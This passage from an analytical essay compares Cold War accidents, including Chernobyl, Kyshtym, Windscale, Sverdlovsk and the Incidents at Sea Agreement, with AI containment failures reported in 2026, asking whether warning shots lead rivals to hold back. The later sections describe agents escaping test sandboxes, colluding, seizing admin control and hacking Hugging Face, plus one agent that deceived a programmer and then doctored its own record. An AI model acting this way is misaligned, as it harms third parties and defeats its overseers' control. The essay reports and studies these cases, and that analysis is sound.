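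Other governments therefore learned of the accident from a neighbour's instruments, and they resented the delay. Five months later, on 26 September, a special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One covers help after a nuclear accident. The other, the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, requires a state to report the time, place and nature of any accident whose radiation may cross a border and affect another state's safety. It came into force a month after its adoption, and the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* now lists 136 parties.

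The governments didn't need to agree on why the reactor had exploded, because a country downwind needs a warning whatever caused the leak. At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts gave a surprisingly frank but seriously incomplete account that put most of the blame on the operators. In 1992 the IAEA's safety advisers shifted much of it to the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly increase the power as they went in.

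Diplomats could also move quickly because much of the drafting was already done, in IAEA guidelines on emergency assistance (1984) and on reporting accidents (1985). The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for a system of prompt notification in his first televised address on the disaster, perhaps because it let an embarrassed government look responsible. The superpowers also gave up little by agreeing to notification. The convention requires states to report reactor accidents but lets them decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, the area in which the superpowers competed most.

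Reactor operators took longer to respond. In May 1989, companies and state agencies from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which spread INPO's approach of sharing experience and reviewing one another's plants. They had the same reason as the American companies, since an accident in any country could turn voters elsewhere against reactors too. But Western engineers would have found it much harder to get into Soviet plants three years earlier, and the easing of Cold War tensions probably did as much as Chernobyl to let them in.

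Some countries turned away from nuclear power. Italians, for example, voted against it in a 1987 referendum. But these were separate national decisions, and neither the conventions nor WANO limited how many reactors anyone could build or run. The last reactor at Chernobyl kept operating until December 2000.

### The incidents at sea

In the 1960s, the Soviet navy began following American fleets around the world. Its ships cut across the path of aircraft carriers, shone searchlights at their crews and aimed weapons at them. The Americans made threatening moves too. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who later led the US Navy, called these encounters a dangerous but exhilarating game of chicken.

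On 10 May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* was trying to keep a Soviet destroyer away from a carrier in the Sea of Japan. The Soviet ship came within 100 yards of the *Walker* fourteen times in about two hours before they collided. The next day the *Walker* collided with another Soviet destroyer. Nobody appeared to be hurt, and the damage was slight. Within two minutes of the second collision, the Soviet ship signalled that the *Walker* had broken the rules of navigation. Twenty minutes later the *Walker* replied that the Soviets had broken them.

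The public heard about the collision at once. The Australian Naval Institute's *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* lists reports in *Time*, *Life* and the newspapers. If anything, the attention made the dispute worse. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016), Gerald Ford, then House Republican leader, suggested letting American captains use their weapons. The head of the Soviet navy, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, accused the *Walker*'s captain of malicious intent and ridiculed Ford in a national newspaper. Washington proposed talks on safety at sea in the spring of 1968, but Moscow ignored the offer for two and a half years.

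#### Why Moscow said yes

The Soviets accepted an American invitation to talks on incidents at sea on 10 November 1970, the day after a Soviet destroyer cut in front of the British carrier *Ark Royal* and collided with it, killing two Soviet sailors. Despite the timing, the historian David Winkler doubts that the collision acted as a warning shot. In a paper in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), he argued that no government bureaucracy reacts that quickly.

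Winkler considered several other motives. The Soviets had just released an American general whose plane had strayed into Soviet Armenia, and may have wanted to repair relations. They also had a fast-growing merchant fleet that Western navies could harass. An agreement would also bring the Soviet navy prestige, as the only branch of its country's forces with a direct relationship to its American counterpart. One Soviet captain gave an American negotiator a simpler reason. His navy had put officers in their early thirties in command of new missile ships, and senior officers worried that some lacked the maturity and skill to handle them safely.

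The growing number of incidents gave the US and Soviet navies a reason to talk, but no single collision seems to have been decisive. Improving relations between the two countries also helped. They announced the 1972 Moscow summit in the same week as the first round of talks.

#### Agreement without an audience

The negotiations took two sessions of nine days each, in October 1971 and May 1972. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to practical discussions between naval staffs, who kept the talks away from political attention. The main disagreement was over a Soviet proposal to set minimum distances between ships. The Americans refused, partly because they wanted to get close enough to gather intelligence, and the Soviets agreed to leave the matter for later.

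The Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed on 25 May 1972, bans simulated attacks on the other side's ships and shining searchlights at their bridges. It also requires standard signals and instructs captains not to hinder operations such as launching aircraft. Naval officers meet every year to go over complaints, and both sides changed their habits as a result. US Navy secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised patterns of Soviet harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped", and that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained (quoted in Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*).

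The meetings continued through some years of bad relations. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days. Officials in Washington considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon lawyer replied that the review was the proper place to complain, and that a delay might let the Soviets claim that the agreement had lapsed. The delegation went to Moscow in May but skipped the more lavish entertainment.

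This case is evidence that rivals do not need publicity to coordinate restraint. The most public incident led to threats and accusations, while private talks produced rules that lasted. Privacy also made it easier to admit fault, which the Soviets did at some of the annual reviews. Publicity may have helped start the process by prompting the American offer of 1968, though that offer was not yet an agreement. In a paper in the Naval History and Heritage Command collection, Winkler presents the offer as a safer alternative to Ford's proposal, which Congress had debated heatedly after the collisions.

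The case is still compatible with the claim that rivals need common knowledge, because when two destroyers collide, both crews know what happened and know that the other crew knows. Only two navies had to agree, each could give its captains orders, and each could see from its own ships whether the other was following the rules. Private talks would face much greater obstacles among half a dozen AI companies, whose misconduct may be visible only in their own logs.

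### Safer conduct and a slower race

Rivals can respond to an accident without limiting their competition. They can adopt rules of conduct for when they meet, promise to notify one another of accidents, or agree on safety standards. They can also go further and restrict what each side may build or test, or how fast.

| Accident | What followed | Time taken | Kind of measure | Did it limit the competition? |
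|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | INPO | 9 months | Safety standards | No |
| Castle Bravo | Testing moratorium | 4 years 8 months | Limit on testing | Yes, for almost 3 years |
| Castle Bravo | Limited Test Ban Treaty | 9 years 5 months | Ban on some kinds of test | Only in part |
| Chernobyl | Two IAEA conventions | 5 months | Notification and assistance | No |
| Chernobyl | WANO | 3 years | Safety standards | No |
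| *Walker* collisions | Incidents at Sea Agreement | 5 years | Rules of conduct | No |

Only Castle Bravo led to limits on the competition. The moratorium took almost five years and the treaty more than nine, longer than any of the other measures. The other measures were easier because they did not require any rival to give up a lead. A navy that stops simulating attacks can still build as many ships as before, and the Soviet navy kept expanding through the 1970s. The superpowers also limited some of their missiles at the same 1972 summit, but those limits came from separate negotiations, not from an accident.

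The ability to detect violations also mattered. Each side could see a reckless captain or an atmospheric explosion for itself, but neither could be sure of detecting a small underground test, and talks on a full test ban failed over this problem. The same difference could arise with AI. If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, the company may find traces of the attack, but it can't easily tell whether a rival has slowed its training.

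Safer conduct can help a race continue. The founders of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) wanted to save nuclear power. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced the fallout that had turned people against nuclear testing, but it let weapons designers keep testing underground. If AI companies responded to an accident by securing their test networks and promising to report escapes, they would make another accident less likely but also remove one of the public's main reasons for demanding that they slow down.

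## Accidents that were hidden, disputed or absorbed

Many Cold War accidents did not lead the superpowers to agree even on safer conduct. Sometimes a government hid what had happened, or denied the cause for years. In the race to the Moon, each side lost astronauts and knew of the other's losses, but both fixed their spacecraft and carried on.

### Hidden: Kyshtym and Windscale

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals. Its cooling system had failed without anyone noticing, and the waste heated up until it burst a 160-ton concrete lid. Thomas Rabl, writing for the Environment & Society Portal, puts the contaminated area at 20,000 square kilometres, home to 270,000 people. The authorities evacuated and demolished more than 20 villages and made farmers slaughter their livestock, but did not say why. The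 regional press speculated that strange colours seen in the sky had been polar lights.

The Soviet Union first admitted the explosion in June 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* reported that about 400 square miles were affected, a twentieth of Rabl's figure, presumably because the estimate included only the most contaminated land.

By then the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had known about the accident for decades. Rabl writes that the agency had a clear understanding of it by 1960 from informants and aerial photographs. In his account, the US government kept quiet to protect the young nuclear industry and to avoid questions about Hanford, its own plutonium site. The Western public first heard of the accident in 1976, from Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet scientist living in exile. NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* reported that a year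 later, a citizens' group that had obtained CIA documents accused the agency of hiding what it knew for nearly 20 years.

The CIA's own papers suggest that it understood the accident less clearly than Rabl thinks. In a secret 1978 memo to the agency's director, *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident*, an official called a massive explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event". He advised against publishing an account of the accident because the agency might be drawn into the American debate over nuclear power and waste storage. Almost 25 years after the explosion, the US report *Analysis of the alleged Kyshtym disaster* still blamed the contamination on general Soviet carelessness and ruled out a waste accident. Soviet records later showed that Medvedev had been much closer to the truth than his American critics, according to Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019).

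Both governments therefore knew that something had gone badly wrong at Mayak. The Soviets could also suspect that the Americans knew, since they shot down an American spy plane over the same region in May 1960. But neither government said anything in public that the other had to answer, so there was no event that both had openly witnessed. The Americans also misunderstood the cause. They blamed Soviet carelessness, which let them feel superior, when knowing that a waste tank could explode would have given them a reason to check the tanks at Hanford. So the two sides had some mutual knowledge of the accident but hardly any of the danger it revealed.

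Eleven days after the Kyshtym explosion, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in north-west England, where Britain made plutonium for its bombs. The uranium core burned for 16 hours. Nobody died at the time, though experts later attributed dozens of cancers to the radiation. The public knew about the fire because the authorities were pouring away milk from farms across some 200 square miles. A committee under the physicist William Penney interviewed 37 people and finished its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* on 26 October.

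The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament on 8 November that he was "anxious to give the House and the country the fullest possible information" (Hansard, 1957). He then published what he called a less technical version of the report. At about the same time, he told his cabinet that publishing the original would not be in the public interest, and officials tried to recover every copy. The original stayed secret until January 1988. A minister then told Parliament that the newly released papers contained nothing about the causes or effects of the fire that was not already public (Hansard, 1988).

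The Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy* quotes an official of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority as saying that the secrecy was mainly meant to protect the country's nuclear links with the United States. Yet the British had given the inquiry's findings to an American atomic energy team. The secrecy may have been aimed at the US Congress, which Macmillan needed to relax a law against sharing nuclear secrets, as it did in 1958. Sharing the findings privately let American specialists learn from the fire without giving Congress a reason to refuse.

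Windscale is a real example of the closed meeting that might replace a warning shot. The specialists who shared the findings could use them to make their own reactors safer, but they had no authority to slow the production of bombs. The members of Parliament and Congress who might have demanded a slowdown had only the shorter version. Britain shut down both Windscale reactors for good but didn't slow its weapons programme, and it tested its first successful hydrogen bomb on the day Macmillan addressed Parliament. Macmillan also assured members that the accident had no bearing on Britain's civil nuclear power stations, and an opposition member then stressed how much the country hoped to earn by exporting them.

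### Disputed: the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk after maintenance staff failed to replace a filter. At least 68 people died. A Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany reported a germ accident that October, and in early 1980 the US government publicly blamed a biological agent. The Soviets replied that the victims had eaten tainted meat. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the dispute through declassified American documents.

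The Soviet story was plausible. Anthrax was endemic in the region, and vets had reported deaths among animals before doctors reported any among people. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine its evidence. He was sceptical, partly because much of it came second-hand from Soviet doctors. The same intelligence agencies also accused Soviet allies of spreading a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a claim Meselson helped to discredit. In 1988, after Soviet scientists had presented autopsy data at meetings he arranged in the United States, he called the tainted-meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax.

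Even people who thought spores had leaked could disagree about what this implied. A 1972 treaty banned biological weapons but allowed research on defences against them. A small leak might have come from permitted research, while a large one would point to a weapons factory.

The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, settled the main question in February 1992, when he told President George H. W. Bush that the outbreak had come from a military accident. He repeated this in a newspaper interview in May. Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk that June. They found signs in autopsy slides that the victims had breathed in the spores, and on a second visit they established that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow plume downwind of the compound. Meselson changed his mind about the cause, but he estimated that a gram or less had leaked, while American weapons experts thought it must have been pounds.

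The Soviet weapons programme had continued throughout. Yeltsin, the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, said the KGB had privately admitted the cause. He had understood that the facilities would be closed, but the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992) reported that he later learned the laboratories had "simply been moved to another region". A new plant in Kazakhstan could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days, using a strain three times as lethal.

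Soviet leaders knew the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak but continued their biological weapons programme. The dispute over the cause made continuing less risky. American allies who found the evidence thin had little reason to punish Moscow, and the treaty provided for no inspectors who could prove them wrong. But Sverdlovsk is an imperfect test of whether an accident can restrain rivals, because the United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and had no programme left to trade for the Soviet one.

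### Absorbed: deaths in the race to the Moon

On 27 January 1967, three American astronauts died when fire swept through their Apollo 1 capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and the hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not get out. The news became public that evening, and NASA published a long investigation report in April.

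The Soviets launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1 86 days after the fire, without waiting to see what their rival had learned. It was the first crewed flight of a new spacecraft whose uncrewed tests had all gone wrong. A solar panel didn't open, and when Komarov tried to land the next day, the parachutes failed and he died in the crash. The Soviets announced his death at once and gave him a state funeral. NASA's administrator, James Webb, asked publicly whether lives could have been saved if the two countries had known each other's plans or cooperated fully.

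Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union sent anyone into space for almost a year and a half after Komarov's death, because each was redesigning its own spacecraft. They had not agreed on a moratorium, although the launch dates alone might suggest one. NASA replaced flammable materials, fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds and mixed nitrogen into the cabin air for launch. Americans flew again on 11 October 1968, and a Soviet cosmonaut followed fifteen days later.

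The race then sped up. In September 1968 the Soviets sent a spacecraft carrying tortoises around the Moon and back. NASA had already been considering a crewed flight to lunar orbit that year, partly because its landing craft was late and partly because the CIA thought the Soviets might send cosmonauts around the Moon first. Apollo 8 made that flight in December, and it was only the second crewed flight of the redesigned spacecraft. Two astronauts landed on the Moon the following July.

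Both halts were restraint, because each side lost time against its rival, but neither halt depended on what the rival did. NASA could make its capsule safe without any promise from Moscow, and then had no reason to delay further. In the game between two laboratories, by contrast, neither can remove the danger alone. An AI company that suspends training until it has repaired a faulty test network is behaving like NASA in 1967, and its rivals can expect it to resume.

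The superpowers agreed in 1968 to rescue each other's astronauts in an emergency, but diplomats had been discussing this for years before the deaths. The agreement did not slow the space race, just as the notification rules adopted after Chernobyl did not limit the number of reactors.

#### Would Bondarenko's death have warned NASA?

An earlier Soviet death involved a similar hazard. On 23 March 1961, Valentin Bondarenko, a 24-year-old trainee cosmonaut, was ten days into an endurance test in a sealed chamber with extra oxygen in the air. He threw away a piece of cotton wool soaked in alcohol, which landed on a hotplate and set the chamber on fire. He died of burns within hours, less than three weeks before Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. The Soviet press did not tell the full story until 1986.

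Some writers on spaceflight have argued that the three Apollo astronauts might have lived if the Soviets had been open about the cosmonaut's death. NASA would have found it hard to ignore, and needed to learn how oxygen could make a small fire deadly.

But NASA already knew that things burn fiercely in oxygen, so news of Bondarenko's death would have added little to its knowledge. American test chambers had caught fire in 1962, and in 1965 two US Navy divers had died in a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber in Washington. NASA had also flown sixteen crews in pure oxygen without a fire, which could easily have made the hazard seem smaller than it was. The astronaut Frank Borman, who served on the review board, told Congress that none of them had fully appreciated the danger on the ground. News of the death might have changed what engineers paid attention to, as vivid events often do, but the most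 likely result is a safer capsule and no halt in 1967, so the race would have moved faster.

### A possible counterexample: Able Archer 83

If secret evidence has led a government to hold back, publicity matters less than the argument for warning shots implies. The best candidate for such a case is Able Archer 83, an exercise from 7 to 11 November 1983 in which NATO officers rehearsed the decision to use nuclear weapons. By some accounts, Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack, and secret reports of their fear moved President Ronald Reagan towards restraint.

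#### Was there a scare?

The first account of a war scare in 1983 came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. In 1989 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board began a secret review that drew on American files and more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. Its report, finished in February 1990, concluded that American actions might unintentionally have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". Jones, Blanton and Harper published the report in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015) after a twelve-year effort to get it released. The report describes Soviet helicopters taking nuclear weapons to the units that would deliver them, and a week in which Warsaw Pact air forces flew only intelligence missions.

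An American general, Leonard Perroots, saw that Soviet forces were on higher alert and chose not to raise American forces' alert level in response. If the danger was real, this was restraint based entirely on secret evidence. The board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because no one had told him what the Soviets might be thinking.

The fullest case against a scare is Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't*, a 2020 article based largely on archives in former Warsaw Pact countries. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance. Soviet officers were listening to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order. The Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons and would have given the best cover for an attack. The Soviet leadership's next meeting dealt only with domestic matters. Miles adds that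 most claims of a near-disaster trace back to Gordievsky, and that Western files show only what Westerners believed about Soviet fears. The KGB's archives are still largely closed, but Miles has the better case on the present evidence.

#### Did it change Reagan?

A false belief can change policy too. Torigian's *Article Review 1024* (2021) accepts most of Miles's argument but points out that Reagan's belief in a scare helped lead him to seek a steadier relationship with Moscow. Several officials, including Robert McFarlane, then Reagan's national security adviser, said much the same, according to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*. On 18 November, a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to reassure them.

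The dates make it hard to give secret reports most of the credit. The diary entry does not mention the exercise. The *Editorial Note* in the official history, Foreign Relations of the United States, acknowledges that American intelligence did not yet have a complete picture of the Soviet response. Reagan called the events "really scary" only after reading a CIA memo in June 1984, five months after a conciliatory speech often taken as the turning point. At least one influence on him was public. In October 1983 he saw *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on a Kansas town, and wrote that it left him greatly depressed. About 100 million Americans watched it that November.

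Reagan also gave up little at first when he changed his tone. New American missiles began arriving in West Germany within weeks of the exercise, and the Soviets walked out of arms talks. The two countries did not agree to scrap such missiles until 1987. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* describes the disagreement over which side had changed its position. The political scientist Beth Fischer argues that Reagan was already abandoning his hard line by January 1984, while others think he stayed a hardliner and accepted concessions from Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985.

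The secret evidence was hard to share convincingly even among allies. When Britain passed on its concerns, some American officials suspected that it wanted to make Reagan soften his language and delay the missiles. The State Department later asked for a version of a CIA assessment that it could share with NATO countries, and that version left out Able Archer. At most, secret evidence helped persuade one man with the authority to change his country's policy. Nothing suggests that it made either side more confident that the other would hold back.

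### The cases compared

The table lists these cases alongside those in which rivals changed their behaviour. "Cheap" means that a rival could adopt the remedy without giving up a lead.

| Case | Public within a year? | Cause agreed? | Remedy | Could rivals check compliance? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Yes | Source yes, harm no | Costly: stop testing | In the open air, but not always underground | Moratorium, then a partial ban |
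| Kyshtym, 1957 | No | No | Cheap: safer waste tanks | No | No joint measure |
| Windscale, 1957 | The fire, but not the full report | Broadly | Cheap: close old reactors | Partly | No joint measure |
| Bondarenko, 1961 | No | Rival unaware | Cheap: less oxygen | No | No joint measure |
| Apollo 1, 1967 | Yes | Yes | Costly in time: redesign | Not needed | Halt, then the race resumed |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 | Yes | Broadly | Costly in time: redesign | Not needed | Halt, then the race resumed |
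| *Walker* collisions, 1967 | Yes | No | Cheap: rules of conduct | Yes | Incidents at Sea Agreement |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | Cheap: training and inspection | Yes | INPO |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Yes | Not until 1992 | Costly: end the programme | No | Programme moved |
| Able Archer, 1983 | No | Still disputed | Cheap: reassurance and talks | Partly | Softer American tone, for disputed reasons |
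| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Not at first | Cheap: notification and peer review | Mostly | Two conventions, WANO |

Rivals adopted joint measures in four of the eleven cases. All four cases became public within a year, and the rivals could check at least part of each agreement. Three of the four remedies required them to give up little. Agreement about the cause seems to matter less than premise 4 implies, because the two navies never agreed on who was to blame for the *Walker* collisions. It may matter more when the remedy requires rivals to give up more, as it did at Sverdlovsk. Publicity alone was clearly not enough, since Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1 were both widely known but did not lead to joint measures.

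This pattern could easily be a coincidence. Eight of the eleven cases became public within a year, counting Windscale. If publicity made no difference and the four joint measures fell among the eleven cases at random, all four would fall on public cases 21% of the time (70 of 330 possible combinations). Windscale is a doubtful entry because the government withheld the full report, and counting it as hidden roughly halves the figure, to 11%.

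These cases are famous accidents chosen to illustrate different outcomes, not a random sample, and a different selection would give a different pattern. Adding the Boeing 737 MAX would make publicity look more effective, while adding the American submarine *Thresher*, whose sinking in 1963 killed 129 men and led to no agreement with the Soviets, would make it look less effective. Anyone filling in such a table also knows the outcomes, which makes it tempting to judge a remedy easy to adopt because rivals adopted it.

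Secrecy distorts the list, and better judgement can't correct for it. Kyshtym and Bondarenko are on it only because someone eventually revealed them. If two rivals once learned of an accident in secret and agreed to hold back, historians may never have heard of it, yet such a case would show that restraint doesn't require publicity. Miles makes a related point about nuclear close calls, which are so few that reinterpreting one changes the overall picture.

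## The AI containment failures of 2026 and what rivals did next

Between 21 July and 18 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that its AI had broken into other organisations' computers. Unlike most of the rivals in the historical cases, these companies compete directly to build the most capable models. Their responses are therefore the closest thing yet to a real test of the argument that warning shots can coordinate restraint among rivals.

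### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which it did not intend to release, could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models at full strength, and it ran them as agents in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. On 8 July agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later investigated without payment from OpenAI. Moody relays METR's finding that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them worked together on the attack.

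The damage was limited. According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, most of the roughly 17,600 agent actions that Hugging Face recovered had failed. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, and the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to be related to the tests. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more damage.

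OpenAI's agents had been behaving like this for two months. OpenAI's technical report, published in late August, dates the first attempt to 8 May, when an agent that could not finish its task offline tried to reach the internet. Other agents had succeeded by 26 May, around the time a team inside the company noticed. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were using company software as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the software failed under the load, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The company took the software offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents got out again the next day.

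OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. No rival knew of them, so they could not have led rivals to coordinate. OpenAI did not hold back either, and its staff treated each episode as a fault to repair.

### The victim spoke first

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. The company did not know whose system it was and had reported the attack to the police. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a separate alert led OpenAI to start an internal investigation, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere. When the two companies compared their findings, they realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

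The public therefore learned of the attack three days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover its own part in it. OpenAI would probably have contacted Hugging Face anyway once it found the stolen credentials, but whether it would have told anyone else is less clear. It had apparently kept quiet for months about the German-language wiki, but in July the victim was well known and had already called the police.

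KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the dates of the other disclosures, which followed quickly. On 30 July Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations it did not name. On 5 August Meta said its Muse model had hacked another company during a test by Irregular, a security start-up, and blamed a misconfiguration. On 18 September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google said its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also during a test.

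Google would probably not have made its disclosure when it did without OpenAI's. It had been silent for four months, and a reporter is far more likely to ask a company about escaped agents after three of its rivals have admitted to them. Anthropic published nine days after OpenAI, using old records it could have searched at any time. The timing suggests that Anthropic's staff learned what to look for from OpenAI's announcement. Meta's case is harder to judge, because an outside tester was involved and might have spoken up anyway.

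Ronald Dye's explanation of how firms can hide bad news also suggests why one admission leads to others. Before July it was quite plausible that a laboratory had never searched its test records for break-ins. Suppose outsiders put the chance of this at 50% before July and 10% afterwards. By the formula √p/(1 + √p), where p is that chance, laboratories would hide the worst 41% of results before July and the worst 24% afterwards. This would have put pressure on the other laboratories to disclose more, even though no law had changed.

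In late September the research laboratory Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. The attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

### What people thought it meant

Booth reports that many people called the July attack a warning shot, and that observers saw it as the first real case of an AI escaping its developers' control. OpenAI also called it a warning shot, and its technical report describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. The report says that every industry should prepare for more such attacks, but it also calls this one an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents off course. In a later test, OpenAI found that the safeguards in its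 commercial product could make such behaviour more than a hundred times rarer. A rival could conclude from the report either that the danger is general or that OpenAI had run an unusual test with the safeguards off.

#### Cheating on a test

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, accepts this explanation and finds it slightly comforting. He writes that the system had not set itself a goal and was only trying to cheat on a test.

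METR found that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had already worked out a trick that would reveal the answer to any task in the test. This complicates the explanation that they broke in to steal the answers, which is what Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had expected to find.

Cheating is still a form of misalignment, because OpenAI would have rejected the means its agents used. An agent that breaks into a company to raise its test score does the same damage as one that wants to harm the company. Marcus himself thought the attack should be a wake-up call, and he recommended slowing down, among other responses. But a company that does not want to slow down can take the cheating explanation as a reason to write better tests instead, which is much easier.

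#### Poor containment

Recorded Future, which sells security intelligence, blames OpenAI's management. It argues that OpenAI should have relied more on other controls, such as strict isolation, live monitoring and automatic shutdown, when it switched off the models' safeguards. Moody dislikes the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and obscures more important issues. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) mentions some security researchers who think that somebody simply misconfigured the test environment.

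Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thought that the whole industry had a problem. He asked OpenAI to publish complete records of the agents' actions and to provide $100 million of computing power for research on defences. The later disclosures support him, because one badly run test cannot explain escapes at four companies. However, they do not show that containment was the lesser problem, since all four may have isolated their tests badly, and Meta itself blamed a misconfiguration.

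Poor isolation only partly explains an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. According to Moody, an agent in one of its tests invented several people and used them to persuade a real programmer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Poor isolation explains how the agent could reach the programmer, but not why it deceived him.

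#### Hype

Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German media laboratory, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that talk of a model "going rogue" shifts the blame from the company to its product and makes the product sound almost alive, and that journalists on a deadline repeat it. Others went further and called the attack a marketing stunt. The columnist Casey Newton collected such social media replies and answered them in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. He wrote that OpenAI had lost control of its models for days without noticing and that the police were involved. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

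Newton allows that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but he doubts this outweighs the harm to the company. The order of the announcements is strong evidence against a stunt. Five days before OpenAI said anything, Hugging Face described an attack by an autonomous AI system, and it had no reason to advertise a model it could not identify. The AI Security Institute does not sell models either. Klingebiel's point about language still holds, because a company can describe a real event in a flattering way.

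#### Regulatory capture

Another charge concerns the rules that companies proposed after the attack. David Sacks made his accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, nine months before OpenAI's agents got out, so it was not based on the incidents. Reed Albergotti, an editor who says he has spent years weighing corporate claims, disagreed with Sacks at the time in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025). He thought that Anthropic's leaders meant what they said.

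In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public, which gave critics more to object to. The Chinese edition of UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's main lobbyists then promised to revise the draft's provisions on state laws. UA.News also reports the economist Alex Tabarrok's reply to the charge of regulatory capture. He argues that real capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are arguing about AI in public and distrust the industry, which weakens its influence.

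A company can believe in a rule and also profit from it. Amodei says that new rules should bind only the companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves it to regulators to draw that line. Whether the rules would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors depends on where regulators draw it.

#### A case for more open models

Some companies took the attack as a reason against restraint. When Hugging Face tried to analyse it, commercial American models refused to process the hostile code, so the company used an open Chinese model instead. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that on 24 July a group of companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open models. Three days later, dozens of them formed an alliance to build open tools for defence. OpenAI and Google signed the letter after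 its publication, but Anthropic did not. Safety advocates, however, worried about open models because users can remove their safeguards and nobody can recall the models.

These interpretations tend to suit the business interests of those who hold them. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who builds or runs AI, Recorded Future sells security, and Anthropic competes with open models. Each may be right about part of the event. But a laboratory could have predicted a rival's response better from the rival's business than from the attack, and premise 4 holds only if the event itself brings rivals together.

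### What the companies and governments did

The table lists the main steps from July to the end of November.

| Date (2026) | Step | Alone or together? | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | OpenAI stops training and running the research model behind the attack | Alone | One line of research |
| 28 July | Staff letter asks for tools to slow AI development | Together | Nothing |
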